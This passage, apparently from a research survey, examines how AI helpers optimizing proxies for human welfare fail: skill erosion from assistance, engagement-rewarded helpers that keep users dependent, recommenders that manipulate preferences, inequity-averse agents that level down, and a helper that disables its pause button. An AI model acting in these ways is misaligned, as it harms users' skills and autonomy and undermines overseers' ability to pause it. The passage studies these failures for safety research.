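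The case for practice is stronger if unused skills fade. Suppose the person in the worked example loses 1 percentage point from their chance of success each round the helper does the task. After ten rounds their chance is 40%, so they can expect 4 successes in the next ten rounds without the helper. Practice would then be better if the chance of losing the helper was above about 38%, compared with 45% if skills don't fade.

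Evidence from the workplace is also mixed. In the same review of earlier research, Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which AI helped customer-support agents learn. Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but their abilities didn't last once they no longer had it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied a larger group, 10,419 people who practiced on the programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025, and looked for a signature of AI use in how they practiced. A stronger signature was associated with slower growth in skill among users with no link to two elite programming competitions, but not among those who had competed in them. One explanation is that competitions that ban AI select for people who used it to support their practice rather than to avoid it. The researchers couldn't assign people to either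 habit, so this is weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

Companies that run AI assistants can record whether people finish their tasks, but those records don't show what people have learned to do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock-formation gap, because available data track the use of existing skills far better than the formation of new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale, since controlled studies are too small to settle the question and usage data don't measure learning.

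Measuring what people can do alone is hard, even in an experiment. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, with stricter warnings, about 25% did.

### Neglect, taking over and keeping people dependent

The evidence best supports neglect as the reason helpers weaken skill. The system's objective doesn't include the person's skill, so it gives a full answer when asked for one, whether or not this helps the person learn. Bastani and colleagues removed most of the harm by giving the chatbot safeguards that took learning into account. People's requests also matter. Among Shen and Tamkin's participants who used the same assistant, some came away understanding their code well and others understood very little. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that users usually asked for the ready-made messages that some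 later regretted.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts current AI systems with a mentor, who puts someone's growth ahead of immediate results. A mentor may refuse to answer a question because the student is close to working it out, but a system that only responds to requests would not withhold an answer for that reason.

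Training could also give a system a preference for doing tasks itself. In the worked example, the helper gets 9.5 successes by doing the task and 7.25 by letting the person practice, so training on success favors taking over even if the person never asks. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* argues that current training methods often encourage agents to complete tasks on their own. The learning trials don't test whether training has this effect, because their chatbots waited for requests and the researchers hadn't trained them on the students' success. A direct test would train copies of one assistant on people's success for different lengths of time, then measure how much of the work each copy takes over.

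A third possibility is that a company rewards its assistant for how often people use it. Suppose the helper in the worked example earns a point each time someone asks it to do the task. A person who always succeeds alone has no reason to ask, while a person who succeeds half the time asks in every round. The helper earns 20 points over twenty rounds if it does the task every time, and at most 10 if it trains the person during the first ten.

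A neglectful system gains nothing from the person's lack of skill, but here the system gains at least 10 points. Telling a neglectful chatbot to give hints may be enough to fix it, but a system rewarded for repeat visits would gain more from hints that never quite teach the person to manage alone. The trials provide no evidence for this mechanism, since none of them rewarded an assistant for bringing people back.

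### Knowing when to stop and hand over

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues (October 2025), learns from existing programs when to hand control back to the human. The training method picks a random point in each program, and a language model estimates how likely the text after that point is, given only the text before it. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold, and then to stop.

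Suppose the model gives the next three words probabilities of 90%, 95% and 90%. The first two together have a probability of about 86%, and all three about 77%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant would write two words and then let the user continue.

The threshold is meant to separate routine text from real choices. When the programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them has little influence on the finished program, so the programmer's effective empowerment at that point is low. The assistant fills in these passages and stops at the next point where the programmer's choice matters. The uncertainty about the programmer's next word, measured in bits, is an upper limit on that word's empowerment, and the method roughly estimates this limit with the language model.

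The simulated programmer was a language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, and its success rate rose by an average of 192% on 554 problems. Gemma had also written the programs in the assistant's training data, so the assistant had learned to predict the same programmer it later helped. That could have made its suggestions fit unusually well, although the method also beat its competitors when a different model played the programmer.

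In the study with 18 people, participants worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the new one and an ordinary model limited to short suggestions, in random order. Afterward, 78% said they would rather use the new assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary model, and people deleted less of what they had accepted from it. For this study, the researchers had lowered the threshold from about 80% to about 6% because people in a pilot tended to prefer that version, so the new assistant continued well past the point where its guess was probably right.

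None of these results measures unaided skill. The simulated programmer couldn't learn from practice, and the human participants worked alone only before they had used either assistant. One of the paper's measures even penalizes practice, because it reduces the value of a correct program for each word fragment the person has to read or write, with writing counting five times as much as reading. By that measure, a correct program is worth about 0.90 if the person had to write 200 fragments, and 0.98 if they only had to read 200.

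An assistant that leaves important decisions to people might still preserve their skill better than one that makes the decisions for them. But it would also fill in code that is routine for a language model, and that code may be new to a beginner. A model that has seen many Trio programs can easily predict their standard opening lines, so the assistant would write them, even though they contain some of the concepts that Shen and Tamkin's participants were trying to learn.

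### Planning for the helper's failure

Heitzig and Potham propose designing a helper to plan as if it might stop working at any step, even if a breakdown is unlikely. A helper that maximizes people's long-term power would then have a reason to avoid policies that leave people too dependent on it.

They require the assumed chance of failure at each step to be greater than one minus the helper's discount factor, which is more than 1% for a factor of 0.99. The helper then expects to fail within the hundred or so steps it plans for, so it has to consider how people will manage afterward. In a stronger version, it also assumes that it could become corrupted and start reducing people's power, which would give it a reason to leave them able to cope if it turns hostile as well as if it stops working.

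The same idea works for a helper that counts the person's successes, as long as it also counts those that come after the helper is gone. Suppose the real chance of losing the helper in the worked example is 10%, but designers make it assume 60%. It now lets the person practice, because 60% is above the 45% threshold. At the real chance, practice gains an expected 0.5 successes later and loses 2.25 now, so the person gives up a net 1.75 successes to be prepared for losing the helper. Designers decide how much present success a person should give up for this preparation when they choose the assumed chance.

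Heitzig and Potham haven't tested the proposal, and it depends on the helper having a realistic model of how people learn. If the model leaves out the effect of practice, the helper can predict that it will fail tomorrow and still assign no value to teaching anyone today.

Reducing dependence could also make a helper easier to pause, because Heitzig and Potham's helper tolerates fewer pauses when its help is worth more. When its help is worth 10 bits, the helper disables its pause button if it expects a pause in more than about one step in ten. If the person's own abilities decline until that help is worth 20 bits, the threshold falls to about one step in twenty.

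### When relying on a tool is reasonable

Depending on a tool is often sensible. Few people who use a calculator could find a square root by hand, and most lose little by that. In the worked example, too, it is better to let the helper do the task when the chance of losing the helper is below the threshold. The right choice also depends on what the person wants. A tourist who asks for a translation of a menu wants to order lunch, while a student may want to learn to read the menu, but a correct translation counts as the same success for both.

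People can make this choice well only if they know what they are giving up. Shen and Tamkin's participants seem to have had some idea of this, since those who worked without AI rated their own learning higher. Contractor and Reyes's students were worse judges, since those with access to AI learned more but rated their knowledge no higher than the others did.

Shen and Tamkin partly accept the case for relying on tools. They left writing code out of their quiz because people can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less in the future. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to check AI-written code.

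Being able to check the helper's work can be valuable even if the helper never disappears. Suppose a trained person catches four out of five of the helper's failures, while an untrained person catches none. Training then raises the success rate from 95% to 99%, or by 0.4 successes over ten rounds, and lowers the threshold for practice from 45% to about 40%. The change is small because the example counts every failure equally. If one of those failures could wipe out a hospital's records, catching it would be worth far more than 0.4 of a success.

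## Inequity-averse agents and levelling down

Designers can also reward AI systems for fairness, usually by subtracting a penalty when some agents earn more than others. A system can reduce that penalty by helping whoever has less or by harming whoever has more. Philosophers call it levelling down when inequality falls because the better-off lose and nobody gains.

In a 2018 study, agents with a penalty for inequality in their reward cooperated better than selfish agents, but some also destroyed a richer player's apples without gaining any themselves. The same penalty can produce both behaviors.

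### Envy and guilt in one formula

The usual penalty comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They wanted to explain why people in laboratory games often share money with strangers or reject unequal offers. For agent i in a group of N, the utility is

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

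Here r_i is the agent's own payoff, r_j is another agent's, and the sums run over all the other agents. The weight α determines how much the agent loses by being behind, and β how much it loses by being ahead. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe these as simplified models of envy and guilt.

Suppose one agent has 4 apples and its partner has 10. If α is 0.5, the poorer agent's utility is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. If β is 0.25, the richer agent's is 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 8.5. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α should be larger than β, but Hughes and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

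The formula compares final payoffs, but in a longer game agents earn rewards at different moments. If two agents take turns picking apples, a comparison at each step would penalize both of them constantly. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

e_i(t) = γλ × e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

γ is the discount factor, and λ also affects how quickly old rewards fade. At every step, the agent's reward is what it just earned minus the envy and guilt penalties, calculated from these totals.

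An apple therefore counts in the comparison for many steps. If γλ is 0.95, it contributes 1 to the running total at the first step, 0.95 at the next, then 0.90, and so on, for a sum of 20. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With γλ at 0.95, that β would penalize a lead of one apple by about 1 in total before discounting, the same as a β of 1 in a game played once.

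### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the penalties with five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, the games Jaques and colleagues later used to test the influence reward. Agents see only the area around them. An agent that fines another loses 1 point, the value of one apple, and the fined agent loses 50.

In Cleanup, the river that agents have to clean keeps filling with waste. The more waste there is, the fewer apples grow, and above a certain level none do. Each game starts just above that level. Cleaning earns no points and takes an agent away from the apples.

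In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if three or more are close by, 2% if there are two, and 0.5% if there is one. Once agents have stripped an area, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step game.

Agents trained only to collect apples did badly in both games. Envy and guilt helped in different ones:

| | Guilt | Envy |
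|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement with five guilty agents | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent |

Guilt works in Cleanup because an agent that eats while others clean earns more than they do and loses reward for it. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean, which makes more apples grow for everyone else. In groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning.

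Guilt works only if enough agents feel it, though, because selfish agents can exploit guilty ones. Hughes and colleagues explain this with a short-run model in which free-riders always earn more than cooperators. Suppose a free-rider earns 3, a cooperator earns 1, and β is 1.5. If 80% of a large group cooperates, a free-rider earns 1.6 more than the others on average and loses 2.4 to guilt. That leaves 0.6, less than the cooperator's 1, so cooperating is better. If only half the group cooperates, the free-rider loses 1.5 to guilt and keeps 1.5, so free-riding is better. In this model, guilt makes cooperation worthwhile only if the share of cooperators is above 1/β, or 67% here.

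Envy works in Harvest because an agent that holds back falls behind the greedy ones, and it can reduce its envy penalty by fining them. Greedy agents then lose points as soon as they take too much, long before the area is bare. The benefit depends on this timing, and it disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty. In Cleanup, by contrast, fining an agent in the apple field doesn't make cleaning any more attractive to it.

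The fines in Harvest wasted what Hughes and colleagues call "huge amounts of collective resource", though the group still finished with more than selfish agents did.

### When destroying a payoff raises utility

Suppose a poorer agent can pay c to cut a richer agent's payoff by d, and it will still be behind afterward. The poorer agent loses c, and the gap shrinks by d − c, so its utility changes by

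−c + α(d − c)

This is positive when

d/c > (1 + α)/α

With α at 0.5, the agent will give up one apple if that destroys more than three of the other's. With α at 5, the threshold falls to 1.2. A larger weight on envy makes the agent willing to give up many more of its own apples to destroy the same number of the other's.

A fine in Harvest removes 50 points from the agent fined and 1 from the agent that imposes it, which is usually more than enough to reverse the gap between them. For example, two agents with α at 5 and β at 0.05 play a game once, and one has no apples while the other has one. The poorer agent's utility is −5. If it fines the other, it ends up with −1 point and the other with −49. It is now ahead by 48, so its utility is −1 − 0.05 × 48 = −3.4. Its utility has risen by 1.6, although the two agents together have lost 51 points.

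The envy term gives an agent the same immediate reward for fining a richer agent, regardless of why that agent is ahead. Suppose the richer agent was stripping an area and the fine makes it stop, so 100 more apples grow. The group gains 49 overall. If the richer agent just happened to start beside an apple, the fine prevents no harm and the group loses 51. The envy term therefore helps the group only when being ahead is usually a sign of free-riding, as it often is in Harvest.

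Hughes and colleagues removed that connection in a game called Take apples. Two players are in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player can press a button that removes every apple the richer player hasn't picked yet. There is no free-riding to punish, since neither player's picking affects the other's apples. Envious agents pressed the button, which is pure levelling down, while selfish agents didn't.

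People sometimes pay to do this as well. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let participants spend their own money to destroy, or "burn", other participants' money. Most burned at least some. According to the formula, someone who pays 25 cents to destroy another person's dollar, and is still poorer than that person afterward, has an α above one third. But many of those who burned money, especially the poorer ones, seemed to consider whether the other person deserved the money. The formula has no term for this, so an AI agent trained on it would punish a hard worker and a cheat equally if they were equally far ahead.

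Guilt can be destructive too, although it takes a larger weight. If an agent that is ahead gives one apple to its partner, it loses 1 and the gap shrinks by 2, so its utility rises if β is above 0.5. If it throws the apple away, it still loses 1 but the gap shrinks by only 1, so its utility rises only if β is above 1. When β is between 0.5 and 1, the agent will share apples but won't throw them away. When β is above 1, an agent that can't share will destroy its own apples.

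Economists usually avoid this by assuming that β is below 1, and Dizaji (2024) states the same limit in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*. In a game played over time, this limit isn't enough, because the running totals can make a β of 0.05 act like a much larger one. The short-run model of guilt also needs a β above 1 before anyone cooperates, because in the short run a cooperator gives up part of its own payoff while nobody else gains.

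### A planner that dislikes gaps

An AI system that divides things between people has no payoff of its own to compare. Its designers might tell it to maximize the total minus λ times the gap. For two people with payoffs r₁ and r₂, where r₁ is larger, this gives

W = r₁ + r₂ − λ(r₁ − r₂) = (1 − λ)r₁ + (1 + λ)r₂

If λ is above 1, the richer person's payoff has a negative weight, so the planner can raise its score by destroying what that person has until the two payoffs are equal.

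The planner becomes more wasteful as λ rises toward 1. With λ at 0.5, it will take 9 from the richer person as long as the poorer one receives more than 3. With λ at 0.9, it will take 19 to deliver just over 1. With λ above 1, it will take from the richer person even if the poorer one receives nothing. This is a Goodhart failure if we judge the planner by what people end up with, because a small penalty favors helping the poorer person, while a large one favors harm that helps nobody.

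A planner with λ above 1 will raise the poorer person to the richer one's level if it can do so without giving anything up, since this both increases the total and closes the gap. But it may destroy some of what the richer person has if that is easy and raising the poorer person is impossible or would require giving up a lot.

### Cancer screening and housing ads

Developers of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as high and low risk, often face this situation when they check whether a classifier works equally well for different groups of people and try to close any gap. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common methods for closing such gaps make classifiers needlessly worse for the group they had served better.

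Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 80 of every 100 future cancers in white patients and 60 in Black patients. Developers can make it flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises the 60 to 70 but leads to some unnecessary scans. To raise it further, they would have to flag people the system rates as very likely to be healthy, which would eventually cause too many false alarms.

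The developers can still close the gap by marking borderline white patients as low risk until the system catches only 70 of every 100 cancers in that group. The system then misses ten more cancers per 100 in white patients and no fewer in Black patients. If the developers report only the difference between the groups, as is common, the change looks like an improvement because the difference falls from 10 to 0.

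This outcome can arise even if developers don't want it. They usually look for the most accurate classifier among those with a small gap, and changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least because those predictions were the least certain. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to change borderline decisions in both groups, in opposite directions.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. With Fairlearn, it appeared for all three fairness measures they tried. They used standard example datasets and first let the program build more complex models so that it could treat the groups differently. The tests therefore show that the tools can produce this pattern, but not how often they do so in practice.

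The worse-served group gained in these tests, so they aren't cases of pure levelling down. The complaint is that the other group's loss wasn't necessary for that gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision lowered average recall, the share of true cases a system catches, for every group. This was probably because the methods made the models worse overall, not because the developers had selected models for equality.

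Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law. A gap between groups is a useful warning, but it becomes harmful when developers choose a classifier for having a small gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum instead, for example that the system must catch at least 75 of every 100 cancers in each group. Catching fewer cancers in white patients does not help meet that minimum.

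Later work has refined this proposal. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a minimum doesn't prevent levelling down if developers then equalize the share of people who reach it, because they could do so by reducing that share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate baseline for each group to rule this out. If the baseline for white patients is the 80 cancers the system already catches, developers can close the gap only by catching more cancers in Black patients.

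When resources are limited, one group sometimes has to lose for another to gain. A clinic that can scan only 100 people a week can't offer more scans to one group without offering fewer to the other. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these unavoidable losses from the avoidable ones caused by the fairness method. Reporting only the gap between groups doesn't distinguish between the two.

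A similar problem has arisen in a system that many people use. In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in who saw housing ads. It agreed to bring the audience that sees each ad closer to the makeup of the audience eligible to see it. The settlement measures the mismatch as

V = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but Meta shows an ad 600 times to women and 400 times to men. The mismatch is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta could eliminate it by showing the ad to women 200 fewer times, which wouldn't help any men. It could also show the ad 200 more times to men who had already seen it, because the measure counts views rather than people.

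*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's system by running pairs of identical ads with and without it. The system reduced the mismatch, but the ads reached fewer people for the same budget. This loss of reach was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues instead split an ad's budget between groups, the ads reached more people in every group than with Meta's system, and advertisers paid less.

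### Is levelling down better in any way?

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the levelling-down objection, most famously in *Equality or Priority?* Suppose some people can see and others are blind. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be better in one way, even though it would help nobody. The objection is that this seems absurd, because a change can't be better in any way if it is better for no one.

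Larry Temkin, who defends equality in *Inequality* (1993), accepts that blinding the sighted would make things better in one way. He denies that anyone should do it, because equality isn't the only thing that matters and the loss of sight matters far more. He also questions the objection's assumption that an outcome can't be worse in any way unless it is worse for someone. Suppose the worst murderers in history were happier than the kindest people who ever lived. Many of us would think something was wrong with that, even if making the murderers less happy would help nobody, and anyone who thinks so already rejects the assumption.

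This is a good reply to the general assumption but a weaker defense of equality. The murderers did something to forfeit their happiness, but sighted people did nothing to forfeit their sight. So someone can believe that desert matters in itself and still doubt that equality does.

Temkin's answer also depends on weighing equality against everything else people value. Unlike a person, a planner with λ above 1 can't do this, because its designers have already fixed the weights and left out most of the other values.

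Parfit describes an alternative called the priority view, or prioritarianism, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off a person is, regardless of how well off others are. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

A prioritarian can score an outcome by adding the square roots of people's payoffs. With payoffs of 100 and 25, the score is 10 + 5 = 15. Destroying 75 of the richer person's payoff makes the two equal but lowers the score to 10. Taking 36 from the richer person raises the score if the poorer person receives more than 24 of it, because payoffs of 64 and 49 also score 8 + 7 = 15. So the prioritarian accepts some waste to help the person with less, but never destroys anything for the sake of equality alone.

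Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down fails under prioritarianism, under the view that everyone should have enough, and under any egalitarian view that also values welfare. They don't rule it out completely, but they argue that developers rarely collect the evidence needed to justify it.

Some apparent levelling down helps people. If one citizen has ten votes and everyone else has one, taking nine away gives the other citizens more influence. A planner that counts votes instead of influence would record only the loss. Designers therefore need to check that they are measuring the right thing before they reject a policy as levelling down.

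### Rewards that rise with everyone's payoff

A welfare function W rules out pure levelling down if it rises whenever one person's payoff rises and the others stay the same. Pure levelling down lowers some people's payoffs and raises nobody's, so it can be split into steps that each lower one person's payoff. Each step lowers W, and therefore the whole change does too.

This holds for weights of any size, any planning horizon and any level of capability, as long as W includes every effect on the payoffs. A planner that penalizes the gap between two people meets the condition only when λ is below 1. The prioritarian's sum of square roots always meets it, as does the sum of two people's empowerment that Yang and colleagues used to protect a bystander. The envious agent's utility never meets it, because that utility falls whenever a richer agent gains.

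*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to groups of learning agents. Each agent's objective at first counts only its own results. The agent can learn to include others' results, but it can't give them negative weight. The researchers added this limit so that agents wouldn't learn objectives that reward them when others do badly. The method improved results for each agent and for the whole group in several games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a simulated traffic network.

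Suppose an agent weights its own payoff at 70% and its partner's at 30%. A fine that takes 1 from its own payoff and 50 from its partner's lowers its reward by 0.7 + 15 = 15.7, so it has no reason to fine out of envy. It would still gain from fining a greedy partner if this saved enough apples later, but it would have to learn that connection across hundreds of steps. An envious agent gets its reward immediately, which is why envy was so effective in Harvest.

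Hughes and colleagues give other reasons not to reward every agent for the group's total. An agent may receive credit for apples it had nothing to do with, which makes it harder to learn what works, and the problem gets worse in larger groups. Agents also may not have access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy. But Hughes and colleagues' own agents need the same information to calculate envy or guilt.

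### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that rises with each person's share. They measure individual power I in bits, based on how many goals a person can reliably achieve, and define the group's power as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over everyone, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much priority the least powerful people get. When someone's power rises, their term in the sum shrinks, so P goes up. Taking power from one person without giving any to someone else always lowers P.

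The formula also favors equality. With ξ at 2, two people with 2 bits each have a combined P of 3, but P is only about 1.9 if one has 3 bits and the other has 1. Extra power for someone who is already very powerful adds almost nothing to P. A robot dividing money between two people will split it equally if each person's power grows in proportion to what they receive. It might still give everything to one person if half would be useless to either.

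A less obvious consequence is that some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to others. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, which is a choice between two certain outcomes. The sum in the formula is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). If one person loses their only bit, their term becomes 1, so the sum is above 1 however much power the others gain. The group's power therefore falls whenever the first sum was at most 1, which means

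k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

When ξ is 2 in Heitzig and Potham's formula, no gain to three other people can justify taking away one person's last bit. Even if each of the three went from two options to a billion, the change would still lower the score.

An objective that sums people's power would easily allow a trade that takes away one person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should have some choices that others can't override. Calling this levelling down would be odd, because the rule benefits the person who keeps their last choice.

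This protection is less complete than a right, however, because it depends on how many people would gain. People don't normally think that a prisoner's rights disappear once enough others would benefit from violating them. With four others instead of three, each going from 1 bit to more than 2, the group's power rises even though one person has lost everything. To protect someone against a million others who start with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 20.

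A formula that never rewards pure levelling down can still reward something very close to it. Suppose one person has no power, another has 3 bits, and ξ is 2. The formula favours cutting the second person to 1.5 bits if this gives the first person just 0.1 bits. It would not favour the cut if the first person gained nothing, but a very small gain can justify a large loss. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists redistribution of power between people as a possible side effect.

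Whether protecting someone's last bit of power is good for them also depends on whether they want to keep it. Landing uses up a pilot's last choice of pad, so a robot whose objective includes the pilot's future power has an incentive to delay the landing, as the copilot did by hovering. Raising ξ better protects the pilot from people who would take that choice away, but it also strengthens the robot's incentive to keep the pilot from making it.

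## Is control over the person being helped the common root?

Every care proxy measures something about people's situations, such as their options, apparent goals, clicks, success at a task or shares of the money. A system that can change these things directly may be able to raise its score without helping anyone. This suggests that all seven failures have the same cause: each system has some control over the person it is meant to help, and using that control increases its reward.

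Control over the person being helped explains steering, preference change and manipulation well, but explains hovering only partly. Levelling down, harm to bystanders and at least one form of dependence would remain even if the system had no power over the person beyond what its job requires.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows what a decision can affect and which of those effects count toward the decision-maker's score, called the utility. It has nodes for the decision, the utility and each other relevant variable, and an arrow between two nodes means that the first directly affects the second. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses these diagrams to define control incentives. A system has a control incentive over a variable when changing that variable is a way to raise the system's own utility.

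Their main example is a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive over it because the decision doesn't affect who gets ill. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility.

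Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable at will. By that standard, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, although it has no means of doing so. The newer definition includes only changes that the agent's decision can bring about, so a helper's control incentives depend on its powers as well as its reward.

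In the diagram for a simple recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click on things they already like. A second path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks, so the recommender can have a control incentive over those opinions. Counting clicks over more steps adds more paths of this kind, because each post can affect the user's state at every later step.

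A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a critique of the lecturer paper, gives an example with numbers. A site chooses five posts in advance, and the user sees each one only by clicking a link on the one before. The user follows a link to a cat post half the time. They follow the first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda link. The expected numbers of clicks are

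Five cat posts: 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031 = 0.97
Five panda posts: 0.4 × 5 = 2

The site therefore shows pandas. To find out whether it has a control incentive over the user's opinion of pandas, we keep the panda posts but hold that opinion where it would have been if the site had shown cats. The user then follows each panda link only 40% of the time:

0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010 = 0.66

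The formal definition makes the same comparison. There is a control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, some situation and some alternative decision d exist for which

E[U] ≠ E[U_(X_d)]

Here U is the utility, and X_d is the value X would have taken under decision d. In this example the two sides are 2 and 0.66, so most of the panda posts' value to the site comes from changing the user.

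A control incentive isn't a fault in itself. A tutor rewarded for test results has a control incentive over the student's knowledge, which is what a school would want. To explain the failures, the single-root hypothesis therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that the causal path from the decision to the reward passes through the person but not through their good.

### Influence without an incentive

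Carey and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive by having it predict what the user would click on with their original opinions. It would then value five panda posts at 0.66 and choose cats. Armstrong and Gorman object that removing a control incentive doesn't necessarily remove the influence.

Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive, flashy sword. The new player loses, concludes that the sword decided the match, and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. The designers could tell the matching program to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the swords had stayed the same, but the program would still get credit for purchases that result from what the player learned about the game. If the matches that teach players most also make them overrate flashy swords, the program will choose those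 matches and change the rankings anyway.

One of the criticized paper's authors agreed that an agent can influence a variable even without a control incentive over it. The paper's later version uses the term "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish such an incentive from control as a side effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) also describes "impact incentives", which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence serves the agent's reward or is only a side effect.

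Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, argue that removing a system's incentive to control a variable leads to safe outcomes only if the variable is "stable", meaning that influence not aimed at any particular result is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. Proving that something is stable remains an open problem. A student's skill probably isn't stable, because a helper can weaken it just by leaving the student nothing to practice.

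### The seven failures compared

| Failure | What the proxy measures | What the system changes | What this affects | Goodhart variant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | The pilot's options | Whether the craft lands | The pilot's options | Extremal | Simulation |
| Steering | Success at the person's current goal | The goal | The person's mind | Adversarial | Argument |
| Bystander harm | The user's options or success | The bystander's room to move | The bystander's options | None for the user | Simulation |
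| Preference change | Clicks or ratings | Tastes and beliefs | The user's mind | Adversarial | Simulation of the whole mechanism; trials and deployed systems for parts of it |
| Harmful influence | Changes in another agent's actions | What the listener expects and does | The listener's mind and payoff | Causal | Argument; the simulations mostly found cooperation |
| Dependence | Success with help | How much the person practices | The person's skill | Causal | Trials of skill loss, but not of stronger optimization |
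| Levelling down | The gap between payoffs | The larger payoff | Payoffs | Causal | Simulation and tests of fairness software |

The Goodhart column involves some judgment. Hovering counts as extremal because Du and colleagues found that a small empowerment bonus helped people land, while a large one kept the craft in the air. Levelling down could also count as extremal, since it appears when the penalty for inequality passes a threshold. The table lists it as causal because the system changes the gap directly without making anyone better off.

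Whether a failure is causal or adversarial Goodhart depends on how the system came to affect the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" only for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. Steering and preference change fit that description if the system learned to change people because doing so raised its score, but a recommender that shifts attitudes by accident does not.

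The strongest evidence comes from trials of skill loss, but these least need the hypothesis that control is the common root, because neglect alone could explain their results. Steering fits the hypothesis almost perfectly but has the weakest evidence.

### Removing the power to change people

We can test the hypothesis by imagining that the system can affect the person only through the intended help. In the diagram, this means deleting every other arrow from the system's decision to anything about that person. If a failure remains, its root can't be control over the person beyond the intended help. Deleting these arrows is more drastic than removing an incentive, because it also removes the side effects.

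Steering disappears if the AI can't affect what people want. A kitchen helper that can only cook, for example, has no way to convert anyone to the easier dish. Preference change disappears for the same reason. On the site with the pandas, showing pandas would bring an expected 0.66 clicks, so the site would show cats instead.

Manipulation under the influence reward also disappears, but almost entirely because of the restriction on what the sender can do. A sender that can only give true directions to food can't lead its partner into a trap. The reward contains no term for the partner's benefit, so the designers would have to define help themselves and build it into the restriction.

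The other cases also require a decision about what counts as the intended help. The diagrams can't settle this, because they would be the same for Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's conversion to exercise. Carroll and colleagues gave these two cases identical numbers. In their paper on manipulation, they also say that a person's beliefs and preferences may not separate cleanly into different nodes. If a designer drew them as one node and deleted the arrow leading to it, a news service could no longer inform its readers.

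The hovering stops only if the copilot can't override the pilot. A pilot who can always bring the craft down will land, however large the copilot's bonus for staying up. But the bonus for a landed craft would still be 0 bits, so the copilot's reward would be as wrong as before. The restriction would only keep the copilot from acting on that reward.

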